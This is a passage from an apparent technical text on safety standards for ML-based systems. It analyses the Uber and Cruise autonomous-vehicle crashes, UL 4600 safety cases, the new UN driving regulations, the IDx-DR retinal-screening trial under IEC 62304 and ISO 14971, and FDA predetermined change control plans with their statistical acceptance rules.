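The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She was looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond.

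The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system. It also found that Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising operators ineffectively and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to pay less attention to an automated system when it rarely fails. As a system improves, its human supervisor may therefore become less likely to notice a failure.

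About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, but they still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules in less than a year, so Uber knew about the problem. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the crash, who had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

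Uber's test division had over 1,000 employees but no safety department or formal safety plan. The head of operations acted as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. After the crash, Uber set up a separate safety department, put two people in each car again and installed cameras that alerted both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away.

### Which standards cover these faults

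| Fault | Covered by | Not covered by |
|---|---|---|
| **Perception:** the system did not recognise a person pushing a bicycle | ISO 21448, as a functional insufficiency; ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS, through requirements for the data and model | ISO 26262, because nothing malfunctioned |
| **Design:** a change of class erased the tracking history | ISO 21448, as a weakness in the intended design | ISO 26262, because the software worked as designed |
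| **Design:** the system delayed and limited emergency braking | ISO 21448, for the same reason | ISO 26262, because the brakes worked as designed |
| **Design:** Uber disabled the factory braking | ISO 26262, which requires an impact analysis before engineers modify an existing system | US federal vehicle standards, which did not require emergency braking |
| **Organisation:** the operator stopped watching the road | SAE J3018, a 2015 guide to testing prototypes on public roads; ISO 21448, as foreseeable misuse | UL 4600, which excludes human supervision |
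| **Organisation:** Uber had no proper safety management | ISO 26262, which has requirements for safety culture and safety managers | AMLAS, which deals with the learned component |

Of these documents, only ISO 26262 and SAE J3018 existed in March 2018, and neither was compulsory. ISO 26262 applies to vehicles in series production, so it did not strictly cover a test car.

A pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk would count as a known scenario under ISO 21448. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators said they routinely encountered such pedestrians, and Uber trained the operators for these encounters. A team following ISO 21448 would have had to improve the system or restrict where it drove.

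ISO 26262 might have supported Uber's decision to suppress automatic braking. As with SMIRK, the standard assigns a lower integrity level to missing a pedestrian than to ghost braking if an attentive driver can step in. Uber wrongly assumed that its operator would be attentive.

### UL 4600 and the safety case

A vehicle with no driver needs a safety argument that does not depend on anyone watching the road. The standard UL 4600 sets out what that argument must cover. The US standards organisation UL developed it with the company Edge Case Research and published the first edition in 2020. The third edition expanded the standard to include trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023).

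UL 4600 is a goal-based standard. The developer writes a safety case for the vehicle and everything its safety depends on, including infrastructure, maintenance and support services. For Uber's system, one claim might be that the car predicts a pedestrian's path correctly even when its classification of the pedestrian keeps changing. The developer would have to support that claim with evidence, such as tests with people pushing bicycles, wheelchairs and shopping trolleys.

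The standard has long lists of topics, called prompts, that the developer must consider. Developers can leave out topics that do not apply to their vehicle, and UL expects them to add any that the lists miss. In *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), UL describes the standard's requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case.

UL 4600 does not replace the other car standards. For example, most developers would still use ISO 26262 for electronic faults and include the results as evidence. According to The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard*, UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no benchmarks for road tests. A developer therefore has to justify its own definition of "safe enough".

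UL 4600 also covers monitoring after release through safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the claims in the safety case still hold. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) distinguishes leading indicators, which can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt, from lagging indicators, such as the number of collisions. One leading indicator is the number of pedestrians that one type of sensor fails to detect.

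Lagging indicators alone take too long to be useful. In 2018, about 1.1 people died per 100 million miles driven on US roads. By the 3/*p* rule, a fleet would have to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was lower. Uber's 50,000 trips around the 11.2-mile Tempe route amount to only 560,000 miles. Those trips could have provided plenty of data on how often the system changed an object's classification, if Uber had treated this as a safety indicator.

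### Whether a safety case can be trusted

The main objection to relying on safety cases is that developers write them to persuade, which invites the confirmation bias that Bloomfield and Rushby warn about. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) describes a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had failed to identify the fire hazard. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because the fleet had flown for decades, and had treated the case as paperwork.

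Defenders of UL 4600 can answer that it limits the developer's freedom to choose convenient evidence. Its prompts make awkward topics harder to leave out, an independent assessor checks the case, and the performance indicators can later show that a claim was wrong.

Philip Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, explains in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that the independent assessor may work for the developer. The assessor mainly checks whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts from the development team assess its technical substance. The developer does not have to show the case to the public or to any outside body.

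The indicators are a better safeguard because they test the claims against what happens on the road. But they reveal only the problems someone chose to measure, and they help only if someone acts on the results. Uber, for example, already had recordings of its operators but rarely looked at them.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then started to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 6 metres. She survived with severe injuries.

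Koopman analyses the collision in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), using investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The taxi was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition", a safe state that an automated vehicle should enter when something goes wrong. Pulling over is usually safer than blocking traffic, but here it injured the woman further because the system had not detected her under the car.

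As at Tempe, the system lost information about a person it had detected. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), it stopped tracking the woman after the first car hit her, then began to pull over without taking into account that it had probably just run someone over. Her legs were partly visible to one of its cameras. Koopman suggests that the taxi should have waited for confirmation from remote staff before moving again. This would have required a rule that the car must stay still after hitting a pedestrian, but no improvement in its perception.

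Engineers could have thought of this hazard without a new standard. In 2017, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, listed minimal risk conditions and behaviour after a crash as safety topics in voluntary guidance. Under UL 4600, a safety case for the taxi would also have to cover the remote staff, because the vehicle's safety partly depended on them.

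Cruise then failed to tell regulators promptly about the dragging. Its remote-assistance contractors seem to have known almost immediately, but its crisis team did not realise until early the next morning. The investigators Cruise hired blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise took its cars off the road within weeks, and in 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports.

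If a company withholds information about an incident, regulators cannot tell that a claim in its safety case has turned out to be false, and other manufacturers cannot check their own vehicles for the same weakness. UL 4600 cannot solve this alone because it lets developers keep their safety cases private, so a duty to report has to come from law.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for two sets of rules on automated driving systems. One is a UN Regulation, under which countries approve vehicles and recognise each other's approvals. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries can use as a basis for their own rules. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the vote as adoption, but the UN Regulation still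 has to go through another stage.

The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July 2026. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months. It can therefore enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. It will not bind countries that object or choose not to apply it yet. The draft covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

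Both sets of rules require manufacturers to have a safety management system, which Uber lacked in 2018, and to produce a safety case. Manufacturers must also test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor and report on vehicles in service. The drafts rely more on these measures than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria, according to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

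Under the UN Regulation, a government authority decides whether to approve a vehicle, which provides a stronger external check than UL 4600 does. But the regulation sets no fixed pass marks, so one authority may accept a safety case that another would reject. Countries applying the regulation have to recognise each other's approvals, so consistent judgement matters more than it would for a simple braking test. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but called them a beginning rather than definitive validation of the technology.

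### UK and US rules

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. Ministers must publish safety principles designed to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company takes legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. The Act leaves much of the detail about evidence to later regulations.

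The Act also makes it a crime for the responsible company to withhold safety-relevant information from the authorities or give them false information of that kind, with heavier penalties when a death or serious injury follows. This covers the kind of behaviour seen at Cruise. In *UN automated driving regulation*, the lawyer Ben Gardner (2026) expects the UN rules to help bring automated vehicles to the UK.

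In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA does not approve them before sale. When the NTSB reported on the Tempe crash in 2019, NHTSA had no standard for automated driving systems. It invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not evaluate them. Only 16 developers had submitted one, although 62 had permits to test in California. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require anyone testing on public roads to submit a self-assessment, and that it evaluate the submissions.

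NHTSA has since focused on collecting crash data. An order it issued in 2021 and revised in 2025 requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. In January 2025, it also proposed a voluntary programme called AV STEP, in which companies would provide independent assessments of their safety cases and safety management.

The new Global Technical Regulation could move the US further towards safety cases. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft as based on evidence that a vehicle is safe enough to sell, rather than on a single measure of performance. The regulation will have no legal force in the US unless NHTSA writes it into federal rules.

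## Medical devices: a retinal-screening system under IEC 62304 and ISO 14971

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, but a company needs authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new kind of diagnostic device. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the first diagnostic AI in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to work without a clinician also reading the image.

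Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Treatment works best if doctors find the disease early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. The IDx-DR screening system lets family-practice staff do the first check.

### Three standards and a clinical trial

The maker of such a device normally follows three international standards, and the regulator separately demands evidence from patients.

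| Document or evidence | Subject | A question it raises for IDx-DR |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13485 | Quality management across the company, including design, suppliers, records and complaints | If a doctor reports a missed case, who investigates it? |
| ISO 14971 | Risk management for the whole device | How could a wrong result harm a patient? |
| IEC 62304 | The software life cycle | Did the developers test every requirement and control every change? |
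| Clinical evidence | Performance on patients | How often is the result right? |

Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer defines the device's intended use and any misuse it can foresee. It then identifies hazards and works out how each could lead to harm. For example, IDx-DR could miss the disease in a patient who has it. The doctor might then tell the patient to come back in a year, and the patient could lose some sight as the disease progresses without treatment.

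The manufacturer estimates how likely and how severe this harm is, and compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk, because the standard sets none. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer should first try to make the design safer, then add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings and training. If the risk is still too high and the manufacturer cannot practicably reduce it further, it may argue that the medical benefit outweighs the risk. This argument is important for a screening test because many patients would otherwise not be examined at all.

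### Software classes A to C

IEC 62304 was published in 2006 and amended in 2015. It sorts software into three classes by the harm a failure could cause, after allowing for safeguards outside the software.

| Class | Worst result of a failure | Main work required |
|---|---|---|
| A | No unacceptable risk | Planning, requirements, system testing, change control |
| B | Injury that is not serious | Also an architecture, and tests of the units and of how they fit together |
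| C | Death or serious injury | Also a detailed design of each unit and stricter criteria for accepting it |

When manufacturers choose a safety class, they must assume that the software will fail. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy on medical-device regulation, points out that manufacturers tend to overlook that this assumption is only for choosing the class. Permanent loss of sight counts as serious injury, so software that could cause it by missing retinopathy belongs in class C, unless safeguards outside the software reduce the risk enough.

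A higher safety class under IEC 62304 requires more documentation of design and code, but no extra work on data. At class C, for example, the criteria for accepting a unit of code include correct initialisation of variables. A neural network can meet that criterion and still miss every haemorrhage in a photograph. IEC 62304 also sets no target for structural coverage, unlike DO-178C.

IEC 62304 has chapters on development, maintenance, risk management, configuration management and problem resolution. None of them requires training images that represent the patients, accurate labels, separate test images or a minimum detection rate. The standard also doesn't cover clinical validation of the finished device, even when the device consists entirely of software. A company could therefore comply with it using a network trained on photographs from a single hospital. The team might identify this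 problem in its ISO 14971 risk analysis, but only if someone thought of it.

### How IDx-DR works

The FDA authorised IDx-DR for adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. This intended use limits the system to a group of patients, much as an operational design domain limits a car's automated driving to certain roads and weather. The system checks for "more than mild" retinopathy, including macular oedema, which is swelling in the centre of the retina. Specialists recommend that people with no or mild retinopathy have another examination in a year, and that anyone with a worse form see an eye doctor.

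An examination has four steps:

1. A member of staff takes two photographs of each eye.
2. A quality algorithm checks the area covered, focus, colour and exposure. If the photographs are not good enough after three attempts, staff dilate the pupils with eye drops and try up to three more times.
3. Separate detectors look for different signs of disease, such as haemorrhages and fatty deposits. Most of these detectors are neural networks, and their developers trained them on more than a million small pieces of retinal images.
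4. Another trained algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into one result, either "detected" or "not detected".

Using separate detectors restores some traceability, because a reviewer can trace the requirement for finding haemorrhages to one detector and test that detector alone. The quality algorithm works somewhat like a runtime monitor, because it withholds a diagnosis when the photographs are poor.

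### The pivotal trial

Abràmoff and colleagues tested the system at ten US primary care practices between January and July 2017. Abràmoff had founded the system's manufacturer, IDx, which funded the trial. To limit the company's influence, an outside firm locked the software before the trial began and kept the results from IDx until the data were final.

The people operating the system had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. The trial therefore tested how the device would perform in ordinary use, where new operators make mistakes. Expert photographers then took a second set of pictures covering more than twice as much of the retina. Three specialist readers graded these by majority vote, without seeing the software's results, and their grades served as the correct answers.

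The researchers enrolled 900 people and could analyse the results of 819:

| Result from IDx-DR | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test detects, here 173 out of 198, or 87.4%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, here 556 out of 621, or 89.5%. The paper's main figures differ slightly, at 87.2% and 90.7%, because the researchers used a statistical model that adjusted specificity for how they recruited participants.

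Both figures exceeded the goals agreed with the FDA, which were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. But the formal statistical test required only that the trial rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could well be below 85%.

A few hundred patients were enough because the goals were modest by the standards of aviation. IDx-DR's miss rate of one case in eight would be unacceptable in flight-control software, but Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found only 33% to 73% of cases. IDx-DR also detected all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form and the most dangerous to miss. By the 3/*p* rule, though, 16 cases are only enough to show that it misses fewer than about 19% of them.

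### Why the result may differ in ordinary practice

A nearly identical version of the system had achieved 97% sensitivity on a laboratory collection of images. Abràmoff and colleagues give several likely reasons for the fall to 87% in the trial. The trial's reference photographs showed more of the retina than the images given to the software, the operators were beginners, and the participants were less carefully selected. The wider reference photographs made the definition of a correct answer stricter, so not all of the drop came from poorer images. Still, a developer who relied on the laboratory figure would have expected the system to miss only 3 of every 100 cases, and it missed about 13 in the trial.

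The trial may also slightly overstate the system's sensitivity. Partway through, the researchers began recruiting patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough people with the disease, and 101 of the 198 cases came from this group. Such patients tend to have more severe disease, which is easier to detect. All 25 people the system missed had disease less severe than the level at which it caught every case. The researchers corrected specificity for this recruitment but not sensitivity. They found no significant effect of blood-sugar level on sensitivity, which is somewhat reassuring, but 198 cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

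Another 73 people completed the trial but do not appear in the main results. For 40 of them, the reference grading was incomplete. If the software had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still above the 75% limit. The software rejected the photographs of the other 33, 10 of whom had the disease. Counting those 10 as misses would reduce the observed sensitivity to 83%. Those 10 people would come to no harm if staff sent everyone without a usable result to an eye doctor, so safety depends partly on how the practice handles rejected photographs.

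The people left out also differed from those included in the analysis. Almost half had lenses that were clouded or that the readers could not grade, compared with a tenth of those included. Black participants made up 47% of the people left out but 28% of those included. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but the two percentages differ by about 3.3 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance.

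### The FDA's special controls

The FDA put IDx-DR in class II, the middle of its device classes, which are separate from the software classes in IEC 62304. It also wrote requirements, called special controls, for every later product of the same type. These appear in *Diagnostic Devices* in the eCFR, the online text of the US regulations, and cover much of what IEC 62304 leaves out.

Manufacturers must test the device on patients under the expected conditions of use and give a confidence interval for every measure of performance. They must measure how much the results vary with the operator and the camera. They may not treat several images from one patient as independent without good reason, just as successive camera frames of one pedestrian should not be counted as separate tests.

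Manufacturers must also train users and test whether the training works. They need a protocol describing how large a technical change must be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Predetermined change control plans now address this subject in more detail. None of the special controls mentions training data. The FDA judges the data indirectly, by how well the finished product performs.

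The label must warn users not to screen for diseases outside the intended use. In the trial, 11 people had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR returned "not detected" for 6 of them. This was not a failure, because the system was not designed to find glaucoma, but a patient could easily take the result to mean that their eyes were healthy.

### The same software in a different population

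Sensitivity and specificity describe how the test performs on people whose condition is already known. A doctor with a positive result needs to know how likely it is that the patient has the disease. This figure, the positive predictive value (PPV), depends on prevalence, meaning how common the disease is among the people tested:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

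Suppose that one clinic has a prevalence of 20%, which is close to the 19% among trial participants whom the researchers recruited before they began seeking high-risk patients. There, the PPV is:

(0.872 × 0.20) / (0.872 × 0.20 + 0.093 × 0.80) = 0.1744 / 0.2488 ≈ 70%

In a second clinic, where most patients are younger and have had diabetes for only a short time, the prevalence might be 5%:

(0.872 × 0.05) / (0.872 × 0.05 + 0.093 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0436 / 0.1320 ≈ 33%

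The difference is easier to see in numbers of people:

| For every 10,000 people tested | 20% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 2,000 | 500 |
| Correctly detected | 1,744 | 436 |
| Missed | 256 | 64 |
| Healthy but referred | 744 | 884 |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 70% | 33% |
| Chance that a negative result is right | 96.6% | 99.3% |

The second clinic misses a quarter as many cases as the first, but two out of three of its referrals are unnecessary. An unnecessary referral does little direct harm, because an eye doctor examines the patient before any treatment. But if the local specialists have a long waiting list, the extra referrals delay treatment for people who have the disease.

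Both clinics run the same software version with the same weights, so every record kept under IEC 62304 would be identical. The change in risk belongs in the ISO 14971 analysis, which must therefore state the population it assumes. The special controls require manufacturers to measure predictive values and to describe the trial's patients on the label. In the IDx-DR trial, 173 of the 238 positive results (73%) were correct. A doctor in the second clinic who relied on that figure would be badly misled.

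The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same across clinics. If the few cases in the second clinic were mostly early-stage, the system would probably miss a larger share of them than it did in the trial.

### Use since 2018

*Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* notes that the manufacturer, now called Digital Diagnostics, has renamed the system LumineticsCore. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, cites the company's own figure of more than 1,000 clinics using it. The review also describes an unusual arrangement in which the manufacturer, not the clinician, accepts contractual liability for the system's results.

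The clearest benefit in later studies is that more people get examined. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites the randomised ACCESS trial, in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. That result concerns attendance, and the accuracy figures from the 2017 trial do not automatically apply to patients under 22.

The same paper cites a much larger evaluation of a competing system, EyeArt, in England's national screening programme. Across 30,405 screening episodes, EyeArt detected 95.7% of the cases that needed referral. This does not show that EyeArt is better than IDx-DR, because the two studies used different patients, photographs and reference standards.

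Changing the camera requires new evidence even if the purpose stays the same. Digital Diagnostics developed a version for a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one picture of each eye, with less contrast and less of the retina in view. According to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, the company tested this version on new patients at eight practices in 2023. Other manufacturers have run similar trials. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of the AEYE-DS system, with more than 1,200 patients in total.

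### Guidance on machine-learning hazards and data

Because ISO 14971 applies to every kind of medical device, it doesn't list the ways machine learning can go wrong. A 2023 guide keeps the ISO 14971 process and adds machine-learning hazards for the team to consider, including poor data, bias, excessive trust in the output and models that continue to learn in service. The US Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation publishes the guide as TIR34971, and the British Standards Institution publishes it as BS 34971.

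A team using the guide for a retinal-screening system might ask whether the training photographs all came from one type of camera, or whether doctors would treat a negative result as a full eye examination. The guide makes such questions harder to overlook, but it adds no requirements and does not specify how much bias is acceptable.

The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles of Good Machine Learning Practice in 2021. Under these principles, developers should use data that represent the intended patients, keep training and test data independent, and base the correct answers on the best available methods. They should also test under clinically relevant conditions, assess how people and the model perform together, and monitor the model in use. The IDx-DR trial took place before the principles were published but met several of them, since it used locked software,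 specialist readers and newly trained operators. The principles are short and general, so two developers could both claim to follow them while producing very different amounts of evidence.

The FDA's more detailed advice, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still in draft. Lenz (2025), in *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient*, notes that the FDA had previously said little about what a first application for an AI device should contain. The draft, issued in January 2025, covers risk assessment, data management, model development, validation, monitoring after release and cybersecurity. It also recommends collecting evidence on whether the device benefits different groups of patients similarly, which is relevant to the people missing from the IDx-DR analysis.

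The draft is not binding, and the final version will not be either. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the agency's second-priority list. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the final version moved to the top list for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The FDA also plans to draft advice on generative AI in medical devices, after publishing a discussion paper on the subject in August.

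### The slow revision of IEC 62304

An earlier attempt at a second edition of IEC 62304 was withdrawn around the start of 2022. The committee tried again and received just under 1,500 comments on its first draft in 2025. In July 2026, Johner Institute reported that a second committee draft would come next, that the final draft was unlikely before 2028, and that publication might be delayed until 2029. The IEC forecast publication in October 2028.

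The new edition would apply to health software in general, including fitness apps that are not medical devices. It would also replace the three classes with two levels of rigour. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), Level I roughly corresponds to class A, and Level II combines B and C. Some German experts have discussed letting manufacturers keep distinguishing B from C in their development plans, which would leave much of current practice unchanged.

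The revision may change little for learned components. IntuitionLabs, a software company, reports that the working draft of July 2026 puts its advice on AI in an annex with no new mandatory requirements. If the final version does the same, a manufacturer could still comply with IEC 62304 without showing that its training data represent its patients, and regulators would have to keep asking for that evidence separately.

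## Medical devices: approving changes to a model in advance

Developers can retrain a network far more often than committees can revise a standard such as IEC 62304, which takes years. Suppose a company sells a retinal-screening system and receives new photographs from clinics every month, which it could use to correct weaknesses it has found. But in the United States, the FDA normally has to review a significant change before the company releases it. If every retraining needs a review, the company will probably update the system rarely, and clinics will keep using a version with known faults.

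The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan, or PCCP. When a manufacturer applies to sell a device, it also describes the changes it expects to make later and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, traces the idea to a 2019 FDA discussion paper.

### When a software change needs a new review

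Many devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. Devices with no predicate, such as IDx-DR, can use the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which has stricter requirements.

A manufacturer with a 510(k) needs a new one for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness" of the device, or for a major change in its intended use. The rule for devices with premarket approval is broader and covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how to apply the 510(k) rule to software.

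RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, summarised the 2016 draft of that guidance, and the trade magazine MPO reproduced some of its questions. Applied to a retinal-screening system, the draft's criteria would work roughly as follows:

| Change | New 510(k)? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Close a security hole without affecting anything else | Usually not | The FDA treats it as minor |
| Correct a bug so that the software meets its cleared specification again | Probably not | The device returns to what the FDA reviewed |
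| Add a safeguard against a newly found hazard that could cause significant harm | Probably | The change involves a new risk control |
| Retrain the network to find more disease | Probably | Clinical performance could change significantly |

Ordinary software updates can fall into any of these rows. Retraining usually falls into the last one, because developers retrain a network to change its performance.

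### The law and the guidance

Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, a manufacturer does not need a new submission for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The section covers many kinds of device. In December 2024, the FDA published its final guidance for devices that use AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*.

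The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025. The FDA Group (2025), in *RA/QA News Roll*, reports that the agency removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy. The 2024 text had cited the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, for example in a list of patient characteristics to consider when collecting data. The revised recommendations on updates and monitoring, as described by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), closely resemble the earlier ones.

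The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may propose another way to meet the law. But once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer must follow it. Departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms for products that companies may not sell. The FDA could then seize the device or seek an injunction.

### Description of modifications

The first of the plan's three parts, the description of modifications, lists each change the manufacturer intends to make and the performance it expects afterwards. The FDA recommends including a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A promise to "improve the algorithm using real-world data" would be too vague, because nobody could tell which future versions it covered.

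The manufacturer must also state how often it expects to update the device and whether every clinic will get the same version. A hospital with unusual patients might benefit from a locally adapted network, but each local version would need its own evidence. The description also distinguishes updates that people review and install from those that software makes automatically. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, including continuous learning, and suggests that manufacturers limit how much these updates can change the device. This is more permissive than EASA's proposal for aviation, which would not let models learn in service.

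For a hypothetical retinal-screening system with the same authorised use as IDx-DR, the boundary might look like this:

| A plan could include | A plan would normally exclude |
|---|---|
| Retraining on new photographs to raise sensitivity | Screening for glaucoma as well as diabetic retinopathy |
| Accepting photographs from another make of camera | Extending the device to patients under 22 |
| Adding the patient's age as an input | |
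| Claiming better performance for a subgroup of the authorised patients, after retraining on more data from that group | |

The law does not allow a plan to change a device's intended use, so a plan could not add glaucoma. Adding younger patients would change the indications for use, which specify the disease and the patients. The FDA allows plans to make some changes to the indications, such as naming an additional compatible device, but finds most too difficult to assess in advance.

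### Modification protocol

The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It has four components:

- **Data management** covers how the manufacturer will collect and label new data, and keep the test data away from the developers.
- **Retraining** covers which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data.
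- **Performance evaluation** covers the tests, the statistical methods and the results a new version must achieve.
- **Update procedures** cover how the manufacturer will install the new version, inform users and monitor the device afterwards.

The FDA suggests a table that links every planned change to the methods for each component. An inspector can then trace a change, such as support for a new camera, to the photographs and tests behind it. This restores some traceability, but does not extend it to the model's weights.

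In the performance tests, the manufacturer should compare the new version with both the original device and the previous version. If the new version misses a target, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release that change. It may repeat the test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. A corrupted image file would justify a repeat, but a company under pressure to release an update might be tempted to look for an unrelated cause as an excuse to test again.

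### Impact assessment

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Suppose the retinal-screening company plans to retrain its network and to support a cheaper camera. Retraining on sharp photographs might improve results with the old camera but worsen them with the new one, which separate tests of the two changes could miss.

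The FDA illustrates the process with a hypothetical patient monitor for intensive care. Its software analyses signals such as blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's.

In one scenario, false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within the margin, so the manufacturer can update the label, inform users and release the new version. In another, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins, which could help patients. The manufacturer has to make a new submission before advertising this, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions and the FDA has not reviewed any evidence for the claim.

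### An acceptance rule in numbers

When the FDA authorises a plan, it approves a test that future versions of the model must pass. The protection this gives patients therefore depends on how well the test distinguishes good versions from bad ones.

Suppose a retinal-screening company requires that a new version's measured sensitivity not fall more than 2 percentage points below the original's in any subgroup of patients. Both versions examine the same photographs and disagree on 6% of patients who have the disease. If the new version detects the disease in 3% that the original missed and misses it in 3% that the original detected, its true sensitivity is unchanged. If those figures are 1% and 5%, its true sensitivity is 4 points lower and it should fail.

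| Patients with the disease in the subgroup | Chance that the worse version passes | Chance that the unchanged version fails |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 18% |
| 200 | 15% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Less than 1% | Less than 1% |

The IDx-DR trial had 198 patients with the disease. Dividing them into four equal subgroups would give results close to the first row, where the rule is unreliable in both directions.

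A stricter rule would require the company to show, with 95% confidence, that the true loss is less than 2 points. If the company also wants an unchanged version to have an 80% chance of passing, the number of patients with the disease it needs in each subgroup is:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.06 / 0.02² ≈ 930

The two numbers in brackets are the normal-distribution values for the 95% and the 80%. At a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, the company would have to examine about 4,650 people to find 930 cases. If it tested each version on different patients, it would need about 3,500 cases per version, because chance differences between the two groups would add to the differences between the versions.

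Checking more subgroups protects more patients but makes good updates harder to release. With eight separate subgroups of 200 cases each, an unchanged version would fail the simple rule in at least one of them about 56% of the time. A company might respond by checking fewer subgroups or by retraining until a version passes.

### Using the same test set again

Retraining until something passes weakens the test. With 200 cases, a version that is 4 points worse has a 15% chance of passing the simple rule. If a company tries five such versions, and luck affects each one independently, the chance that at least one passes is:

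1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 56%

On a single test set, the results would be partly linked because the versions would tend to succeed and fail on the same photographs, so the true figure would be between 15% and 56%.

The company can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence each time. To keep the overall risk of accepting a bad version at 5% across ten attempts, it can allow a 0.5% risk on each. The 1.645 in the formula then becomes 2.576, and the number of cases rises from about 930 to about 1,750.

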